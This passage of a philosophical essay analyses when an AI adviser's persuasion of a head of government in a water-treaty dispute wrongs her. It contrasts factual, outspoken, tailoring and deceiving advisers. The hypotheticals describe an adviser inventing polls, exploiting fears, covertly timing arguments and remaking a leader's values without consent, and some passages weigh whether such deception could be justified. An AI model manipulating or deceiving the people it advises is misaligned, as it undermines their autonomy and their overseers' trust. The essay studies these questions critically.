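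The third approach is common among skilled persuaders. Marshall's main example is a technique that David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested on American voters. Canvassers listened without judging, exchanged personal stories, and encouraged voters to draw their own conclusions about transgender people or undocumented immigrants. Conversations of about ten minutes shifted opinions by several percentage points for months. The canvassers seemed open-minded but had a result in mind, and they did not mention that they used stories partly because stories make people less critical.

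Marshall does not want people to stop persuading each other. Informed consent can remove the disrespect. Good consequences can outweigh it, though the persuader may still owe an apology. Consent has limits, because a man who sits behind a sign inviting strangers to change his mind about the moon landings may not realise how much he would lose if someone succeeded.

How far this applies to the head of government depends on which belief the adviser challenges. Challenging her country's claim to the river could threaten her reputation and friendships, but she could perhaps start to care about the farmers without losing much.

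### Nozick on arguments that force belief

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick worried about the aim of argument. He observed that children think arguing means shouting at people and pushing them around, and he asked whether philosophical argument is so different. In a passage quoted in Schmidtz's *Robert Nozick* (2002), he writes that a strong argument "forces someone to a belief", whether the person wants to believe it or not. Anyone who doesn't mind being called irrational can still refuse, so Nozick joked that philosophers may need arguments so powerful that they set up reverberations in the brain and kill anyone who rejects the conclusion. *Explaining Nozick* (1982), a review of the book in *Reason* magazine, reports that he refused to argue directly for his own answers because he regarded this as coercive philosophy.

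He hoped for a kind of writing in which author and reader explore a view together, and the reader moves only as far as she is ready to. He admitted he lacked the skill to write this way. An adviser might come closer, because it can stop when the head of government has had enough and return to the subject only if she asks.

Strong arguments probably don't coerce people. A careful reader cannot reject a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but hardly anyone feels bullied by it. She has to accept the conclusion by her own standards, and the author has only shown her what those standards imply. Someone who makes a threat creates the penalty for refusing, while someone who gives a good argument mostly reveals a downside that already existed, much as a doctor does when he reports a test result. If the listener would have preferred not to know, her complaint is the one Davis describes,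 that she was told against her will. That complaint would apply equally to a weak argument she had asked not to hear.

### Four versions of the adviser

Four advisers might respond to the head of government's request for a treaty as follows.

- The factual adviser answers her questions, and describes the farmers' harvests only where they affect the talks.
- The outspoken adviser does the same, and then adds a page, labelled as something she did not ask for, on why the farmers deserve the water.
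- The tailoring adviser has built a detailed model of her from years of conversations. It says only true things, but it picks the arguments and their order to suit her. It begins with her grandparents' farm and saves the refugees for the week of a war memorial service.
- The deceiving adviser invents a poll showing that voters will punish her for a harsh treaty, or keeps returning to her fear that her daughter will despise her.

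The table shows which objections apply to each of them.

| Objection | Factual | Outspoken | Tailoring | Deceiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The influence is hidden | No | No | Yes, unless it explains its method | Yes for the poll, not always for the fear |
| It bypasses her reason | No | No | Mostly no | Yes for the fear, not clearly for the poll |
| It leads her away from good standards of belief, desire or emotion | No | No | Only if she ends up with a lopsided view | Yes |
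| It shows paternalistic distrust | No | Depends on its manner | Not openly | Not openly |
| It acts against her will | No | Yes, if she asked it not to argue | Yes | Yes |
| It holds back true evidence she would want | No | No | Often | Often |
| It mishandles beliefs she needs | No | Possibly | Yes | Yes |

Whether the factual adviser is blameless depends on why it chose its facts. It could write the same paragraph about failed harvests to forecast the neighbour's next move or to make her feel sorry for the farmers. In the second case, it would be a tailoring adviser.

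The outspoken adviser does not manipulate her by any of the three accounts, and it stays within the main developers' published rules. Tsai's conditions don't quite fit it either, because they concern distrust in a person's ability to look after her own well-being, and this adviser is speaking up for the farmers. Galley, following the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, extends paternalism to anything a person should control herself, including her moral judgement. Even then, a single page that she is free to answer or ignore is very different from Peter's evening with Claire. The best objection is Davis's. If she told the adviser to leave her values alone, the page goes against her will, however honest and polite it is. It is much less clear that she has a complaint if she never said so, though a page every day would be worse than a single page.

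The accounts differ most on the tailoring adviser. Each of its arguments appeals to the leader's reason, so it is hard to say that the adviser bypasses reason. If it sincerely thinks that the farmers matter as much as its arguments suggest, it may be acceptable on Noggle's account as well. Breakey would allow it to put some arguments before others but not to conceal the leaking canals. Mitchell's reasoning goes further, because the leader may be misled about the adviser even if she learns about the canals. She thinks that it talks about her grandparents because they are relevant, but it would have talked about national glory to a different leader.

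The best explanation of what is wrong here is that the influence is hidden. She doesn't know that the adviser timed the refugees to follow a memorial service, and she would probably feel manipulated if she found out. This objection is weaker if the adviser tells her in advance how it chooses its arguments and she lets it continue. So is Marshall's, but only if she understands how well the method works.

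Almost any considerate conversation involves some tailoring. A good teacher chooses examples that a particular student will care about. Jones and Bergen suggest that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion when someone uses facts selectively. It seems fair to ask what the selection is for. A teacher picks an example to help the student see whether a claim is true, while the tailoring adviser picks whatever will get the person it advises to agree, even if another argument would be clearer.

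Everyone agrees that the adviser wrongs a head of government by deceiving her, but the accounts explain different parts of what it does. She can reason perfectly well about an invented poll, so the lie gives her false evidence without bypassing her judgement. Playing on her fear does bypass her judgement, but the adviser could do that openly. Noggle's account covers both, since the adviser wants her to hold a false belief and to feel more fear than she has reason to. It also explains why an accurate warning would be acceptable. If her daughter really would be ashamed of her, the adviser could say so once without manipulating her.

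### Whether the gap in ability matters in itself

Suppose the outspoken adviser is vastly more intelligent than the head of government it advises, everything it says is true, it hides nothing, and she hasn't asked it to keep quiet. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult convincing a child to do something that is not in the child's interest. Adults also persuade children of things that are true and good for them. Breakey treats parents and teachers as a case where withholding misleading evidence may be less wrong, or not wrong at all, but the head of government has not agreed to be anyone's pupil.

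Being better at something does not give anyone authority over another person's choices. In LSE's *Identity Threat*, a student named Ursula may admit that her friend Tina is better equipped to choose where Ursula should study. She can still resent Tina for steering the choice, because she never agreed that Tina was entitled to guide her. But a true belief that someone reasons less well is not insulting. Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, argues that a state does not deny or diminish a citizen's moral status by acting on a justified negative judgement of his capacities. An AI adviser that knows Ursula intimately and serves millions of other people has something in common with both Tina and the state.

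A human counsellor and the adviser might happen to write the same true and open page about the farmers, word for word. If the counsellor's page doesn't wrong her, it is hard to see how the adviser's could, just because the adviser is cleverer. The relevant difference is that the counsellor wrote the only page he could think of, while the adviser may have compared ten thousand and identified the one that would move her most. She has little to complain about if it chose the page that explained the matter best. But if it chose the page she was least able to resist, it tailored its argument to her, even though every sentence is true.

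Jones and Bergen define persuasion as influence that a person can, in principle, resist. If resisting means being able to disagree, a perfectly clear proof would fail this test, so a better test is whether she could resist the argument if it were unsound. She can't be convinced by a false proof that she has checked properly. But the superhuman adviser imagined earlier would convince her of 90 per cent of the false claims it argued for, so her beliefs would depend much more on what it chose to argue for than on what is true. Marshall makes a similar point about puppeteers, who can make a puppet nod at an absurd idea as easily as at a sensible one. Even if the adviser never misused this power, she would be relying on its goodwill in a way that she does not rely on a counsellor whose bad arguments she can usually see through.

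The gap also makes it harder for them to reason as equals. Marshall and Galley both think respect includes being open to learning from the other person. The adviser can meet this standard if a good objection from her would change its view, even if she rarely finds one. She may know things that it does not, such as what her grandparents' neighbours did when their wells failed. It could also help her object by giving her the best case against its page and telling her why it chose its arguments. A method of persuasion fails Breakey's "sunlight test" if it works only when the listener doesn't know about it. If her new concern for the farmers would disappear once she read the adviser's notes on how to produce it, the adviser did not change her mind by argument alone.

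## Whether later approval or power over others makes the persuasion acceptable

A year into the treaty talks, the head of government cares about the farmers and is glad that she does. She thinks she used to be callous, and she tells her daughter that the adviser did her a favour. The adviser may still have wronged her, even though she isn't complaining, because its persuasion produced her gladness as well as her concern for the farmers. Other people also have a stake in what she wants.

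### Approval that the persuasion produced

Governments face a similar problem when they "nudge" people, or steer their choices without forbidding any option. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the term, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as judged by themselves. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses a concern that Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul later raised about this test. Some nudges lead people into experiences that change their values, and these people will then call the nudge legitimate only because their values have changed.

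The head of government also judges her concern for the farmers by values that now include that concern. If the adviser had taught her to care about national glory instead, she would be just as glad of that change. Her approval is therefore almost no evidence that the change was for the better, and neither is her conviction after reading a brilliant page.

Whole communities can also come to approve of a change they made under pressure. Forethought's essay on moral convergence cites the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, but that doesn't show that the pressure was legitimate.

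Later approval still has some value as evidence. If she came to regret the change, her regret would count heavily against the adviser, because persuasion this effective would usually leave her content. Her approval would be stronger evidence if it rested on values the adviser had never influenced. For example, she might always have hated being lied to and, after learning exactly how the adviser worked, find nothing she would call a lie. But an adviser that talks with her every day about everything may influence nearly all of her values.

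### Choosing for a self with other values

Her earlier self would have disapproved of the change, and it isn't obvious why her later opinion should count for more. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes a core belief, value or practice. Parenthood is the usual example. As *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) points out, many parents come to prefer having had the very child they had, so a person may disagree with their earlier self even about which preferences to have.

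Paul's chapter *Becoming a Vampire* considers two ways of deciding whether to have such an experience. A person can weigh the incomplete evidence by her present preferences, or she can rely on facts about how people in general respond. The second way would serve the head of government badly, although it sounds more objective, because even if every leader who had used the adviser reported being delighted, she would learn only that it reliably delights the leaders who use it.

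In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew proposes that someone whose values may change should think of himself as a collective of selves with different values, and decide on behalf of them all.

One simple version of this gives each self a weight. Without advice, the talks are worth 0.5 to the head of government, as before. A treaty she signs after a change is worth 0.2 by her present values and, say, 0.9 by her new ones. If her present self has weight *w*, then consulting an adviser that is certain to change her pays if

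0.2*w* + 0.9 × (1 − *w*) > 0.5

which means that *w* must be below about 0.57. With equal weights she should go ahead, although by her present values alone she should refuse.

However, the adviser can influence one of these numbers. If it also makes her adore whatever treaty she signs, the 0.9 becomes 1, and she should consult it even if her present self has a weight of 0.62. An adviser could make itself look more worth consulting by making her easier to please. To prevent this, the sum would have to count only values that she acquired in an acceptable way. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that philosophers have hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy, though they have written a lot about how a value must arise to be a person's own.

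### Approving of how the value arose

John Christman has offered two versions of such a test. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes the first. On this version, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended. Her lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

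*Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* sets out Christman's later version, in which a person is autonomous if she would not feel deeply alienated from the value when reflecting on it now, knowing how it arose. Feeling deeply alienated would mean wanting to repudiate the value and resist its effects. Christman imagines a revolutionary who remains devoted to her cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her. If she would disown her devotion on discovering this, it isn't autonomous. But people can dislike how they acquired a trait and still accept the trait. For example, someone may think her upbringing was too restrictive and still be content with the character it gave her.

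The two versions lead to different conclusions about the head of government. She had asked the adviser to leave her values alone, so if she had noticed in the spring that her concern for the farmers was growing, she would have resisted the change. She is therefore not autonomous under the first version. In the autumn she learns that the adviser chose the week of a memorial service to remind her of the refugees. She is annoyed but does not want to stop caring about the farmers, so she is autonomous under the second version.

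The second version has the same problem as later approval, because her changed self does the reflecting. Christman guards against this by excluding reflection under influences that guarantee a particular verdict, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that severely limits questioning. A superhuman adviser may be another such influence if she works through her doubts in conversation with it. She would do better to reflect with people who don't use it.

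Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, doubts that this fix is enough. He discusses pairs of people with identical minds, one of which developed in the ordinary way, while a neurologist implanted the other against the person's will. Most people think that only the first person is autonomous. But how someone reacts to her history depends on the mind she has now, and the neurologist could have implanted a mind that doesn't object to implants.

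A value can also fail the test even though it is the person's own. Christman discusses a similar worry using the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who loves his cousin but is married and was raised as a strict Christian. When Jude reflects on his feelings, he tells himself that they are only friendly concern. A head of government who grew up hearing speeches about the national river might similarly disown a real sympathy for the farmers.

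### Implanted values

Alfred Mele's best-known examples are more extreme. An exceptionally nice person who worked hard to become that way wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer, which manipulators gave her overnight without her consent, and she acts on them that morning. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, argues that someone is not responsible for an action if four conditions hold:

1. For years, her values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
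2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Very recent manipulation, for which she was not responsible and to which she did not consent, changed her values suddenly and radically.
4. Because of the change, she either cannot bring herself to act otherwise, or can do so only because of other values that the manipulation gave her.

The head of government does not meet these conditions. Her values changed over a year of conversation, and her old loyalty to her voters still gives her a reason to keep the water, so by this test she is responsible for the treaty she signs. The adviser may still have wronged her, just as a flatterer who talks a man into a bad marriage may have treated him badly even though the man is responsible for his vows.

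Mele's account of autonomy, as Weimer describes it, covers a little more. A person does not hold a value autonomously if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life and, as a result, is practically unable to shed it. An honest page about the farmers engages these capacities, so it passes this test. If the adviser plays on her fears when she is tired, it comes closer to bypassing them.

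The ability to shed a value also matters when the person chose it freely. In one of Mele's cases, an addiction specialist named Alice deliberately makes herself addicted to heroin to study the experience. She later judges that she should stop, and finds that she can't. Although she developed the desire autonomously, she no longer controls whether she keeps it.

As long as the adviser renews the head of government's concern for the farmers every morning, it is hard to know whether she could stop caring about them. Six months without the adviser would be a fairer test. But a superhuman adviser could leave her able to drop the concern while making sure that she never judged it best to do so.

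Harry Frankfurt, whom Mele quotes as an opponent, thinks history is irrelevant to responsibility. If someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits well enough with the rest of his mind, "it really does not matter how he got that way". On this view, the head of government's wholehearted concern makes her fully responsible for the generous treaty. But Frankfurt's claim about her responsibility doesn't settle whether the adviser should have persuaded her.

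*Autonomy and Indoctrination* (2019) argues that the main accounts all miss an important kind of influence. Recruits to the Islamic State often reason and reflect a good deal before adopting its views, so the recruiters don't simply bypass their judgement. The article attributes the loss of autonomy to emotional dependence, which can keep people from reasoning their way to certain conclusions. A leader with nobody else to confide in might come to depend on her AI adviser in a milder way, and find it hard to reach a conclusion that would disappoint it. Such dependence doesn't always change people. Dionysius, for example, craved Plato's praise but kept his old way of life.

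### Consent before the persuasion starts

Permission she gave before she first used the adviser has a clear advantage over later approval, because the adviser cannot have produced it. If such permission is required, the persuasion in the river case was wrong, because she asked only for help with a treaty. If she had said at the start that she wanted to be told whenever her aims seemed mistaken, the page about the farmers would have been part of what she asked for.

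Her permission would cover less than it seems to. Agreeing to hear arguments doesn't mean agreeing to let the adviser time them for the days when she is most easily persuaded. She also can't know in advance what it would be like to have the values she might acquire. Patients consent to operations they have never experienced, but a surgeon can usually tell them how often things go wrong, and nobody can give her such figures. If she renews her permission after a year of daily conversations, the renewal may itself be a result of the adviser's influence. She might therefore do best to give a narrow permission at the start, such as letting the adviser send her one page a month that her colleagues can also read.

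### What her more reflective self would want

The adviser might argue that a wiser version of the person it persuaded, with full information and unlimited patience, would thank it. Some philosophers hold that what is valuable for a person is whatever this idealised self would value. This view helps explain how people can be wrong about their own values. Someone who is passionate about a cause only because she wants to impress a friend might give it up once she understood her motive.

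According to Forethought's essay, which cites an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, many people would probably see their idealised self as an undesirably alien creature. One problem is that there are many ways to idealise someone. The head of government would need a mind far larger than any human's to hold all the relevant information, and that mind might value things she could never understand. It isn't obvious why she should defer to it. Even modest reflection could lead her to different conclusions if she read the same books in a different order. Forethought's essay gives the example of two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Two courses of reflection by the same person could likewise move further apart the longer they continued.

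It is also hard to decide what counts as reflection and what counts as brainwashing. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists. Its readers say it opened their eyes, while an altruist who hasn't read it may think it ruins people. To consult the altruist's idealised self, we must first decide whether that self has read the novel. The same question applies to the adviser's page about the farmers.

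If the powerful person's present preferences determine which kind of reflection counts, those preferences cannot be corrected. If her idealised preferences determine it, the argument is circular, as when a group tries to use the best voting system to choose the best voting system.

She can still treat the conclusion her wiser self would supposedly reach as one more piece of advice. It deserves more weight if many different ways of reflecting, including ones she trusts, would lead her to the same conclusion. Perhaps almost none of them would leave her indifferent to children without drinking water, although they might lead her to different views on how to divide the rest of the river. But the choice to defer would be hers, and an adviser that changes her without asking cannot claim to be carrying out her will.

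### A standard outside the listener

Researchers can judge an AI's influence by comparing it with that of a process people already regard as fair, rather than relying on the listener's own verdict. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the survey again.

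Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, including a wealth tax, ranked-choice voting and rules for how human-like chatbots should be. They asked 4,088 Americans for their views before and after a conversation of about ten minutes with one of six AI models. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the proposals, and the rest talked about travel. According to their supplement, the researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone and encouraged participants to use the chatbot as a discussion partner.

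About 44 per cent of the people who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. After these conversations, support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls. Conversations about travel produced no such pattern. The six models had similar effects.

One notable difference was that the polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the AI conversations barely changed it (by 0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that users may have heard more of what they wanted to hear from the models than they would have from political opponents, but they did not test this.

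The benchmark is based on the assumption that a deliberative poll changes minds mainly through reasons that participants recognise and endorse, so AI influence in the same direction as the poll is more acceptable unless something else counts against it. The researchers acknowledge that organisers must choose what goes into the briefing materials, that the ideal comes from Western liberal democracy, and that an AI system might sometimes inform people better than a poll does. They also warn that two processes can move opinion in the same direction by very different means. This seriously limits the benchmark's use for judging an adviser, because an adviser that lied could match the polls as well as one that told the truth.

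The benchmark also compares many people's average opinions about policy, whereas the head of government is one person whose final values may have changed. Still, someone could hold a deliberative poll on the river. If a random group from both countries moved towards sharing the water after hearing from cotton growers and farmers, her similar change would seem less likely to come from the adviser's peculiar aims. The choice of whom to invite would matter a great deal, since a poll of only her own citizens would leave out the people whose wells are at risk. A favourable result would be evidence that her new aims are reasonable, but it wouldn't show that the adviser respected her in changing them.

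### The claims of the people downstream

A head of government who cares nothing for foreigners can do them far more harm than a retired clerk with the same attitude, for example by emptying foreign farmers' wells. One side of the dispute argues that the farmers' claim to water outweighs her interest in keeping her values, and that an officeholder has no private right to be left unpersuaded about the business of the office. A judge may ignore people at home but wrongs a party to a case by refusing to listen to them. By the same reasoning, the head of government owes a hearing to the people whose water she is about to take.

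The farmers are also badly placed to demand one. The Forethought essay says that much moral progress happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and organised, which cannot help people who are unable to speak up for themselves. The farmers can speak, but they have no vote in her country, and her diplomats hear mostly from the farmers' government. The adviser's page may be the only statement of the farmers' case that reaches her.

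This argument supports giving her the page more clearly than it supports changing what she cares about. The farmers need water, and a treaty that reliably provides it would meet their claim even if she resented sharing it. Britain pressed many countries into abolishing the slave trade without having to make their rulers care about the people they had enslaved. Anyone who wants to change her final values for the farmers' sake should therefore explain why bargaining, law or public pressure would not be enough. There may be a good answer, since if she shares the water only because the neighbour could close its ports, the farmers will lose it when that threat disappears.

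The means should also be proportionate to what is at stake. Most people would forgive an adviser for a lie that saved a village from dying of thirst, but far fewer would forgive it for playing on her fears for a year to win the farmers another 5 per cent of the flow. Even when the farmers' claims justify deceiving her, the adviser may owe her an explanation afterwards.

### The people who gave her the job

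The opposing argument starts from the voters. In the liberal tradition that Christman describes, political power is legitimate only if autonomous citizens can endorse the principles behind it. The head of government's voters chose her partly because she promised to keep the water. If an adviser remakes her aims, she stays in office, but her voters lose the programme they chose without an election, and influence over it passes to whoever shaped the adviser. If the neighbour's government uses the same system, one group of developers could be shaping both governments' aims in the negotiation.

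For an elected leader, this objection depends heavily on whether the persuasion is public. Her mandate doesn't prevent her from using her own judgement. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a representative owed them his judgement as well as his effort. Hardly anyone would say that a minister who persuaded her over dinner had usurped the voters' power, but voters know who the ministers are, and parliament can question them. An adviser that publishes its page about the farmers is in a similar position, provided that she tells the voters what changed her mind and they can remove her for it. The objection has much more force if the persuasion is secret, or if she signs a fifty-year treaty before the next election.

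Her consent to being argued with would not fully answer the voters' objection, because the mandate belongs to them too. Parliament could answer it by requiring the adviser to describe how every treaty would affect people abroad. But the voters' mandate to bargain hard doesn't entitle her to take the drinking water of people who had no vote.

Most of the objection about mandates does not apply to a dictator, since nobody freely authorised his aims. The case for persuading him is also stronger, because his subjects have claims against him and cannot vote him out. An argument that changes his mind might be the only peaceful way to protect them.

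But the worry about whoever shapes the adviser is greater when the ruler is a dictator. Someone who controls what a dictator wants controls the state, without the courts, parliament and press that limit anyone influencing an elected leader. His subjects might be ruled more gently but have no more say than before, and if the developers changed their minds, or a spy service took over the system, no institution could stop them. An adviser that cared about his subjects would therefore have more reason to persuade him to accept an independent court or a free election than to adopt its own policies.

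### An adviser with a mistaken moral view

Both the farmers' side and the voters' side become harder to judge if the adviser is wrong about morality. An adviser might believe that only the total harvest matters. Cotton fields upstream yield more per litre than vegetable plots downstream, so it tries to persuade a kinder leader to stop sympathising with the villages. Once it has succeeded, she is glad. She would not disown her new outlook if she learned how it arose, and because the change was gradual, she doesn't meet Mele's four conditions. She may also have agreed beforehand to hear the arguments. Her new values can count as her own by these tests and still be cruel.

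This adviser could also defend its persuasion by saying, sincerely, that the people its policy would feed matter more than a leader's wish to keep her values. But mistaken advisers could use a rule that permits any means of persuasion when enough is at stake too, so people should judge the rule by what both mistaken and correct advisers would do with it. Open argument does better by this standard because it lets critics such as ministers and engineers respond, which they couldn't do if they didn't know about the campaign.

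The number of leaders who use the same adviser also matters. Suppose forty leaders each have a separately developed adviser, and each adviser has a 10 per cent chance of holding a badly mistaken moral view. On average, four leaders would have a mistaken adviser, and the other thirty-six could object. If all forty used one system, there would be a 10 per cent chance that all of them had a mistaken adviser.

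Requiring the adviser to respect an elected leader's mandate would protect her aims from the adviser's mistakes, but it would also keep the adviser from changing those aims when it is right and the voters are wrong. If the adviser does change her aims, voters who dislike the result can replace her, unless they have consulted the same system and been persuaded too. A dictator whose aims it changed would stay in power, and the adviser could keep answering his doubts.
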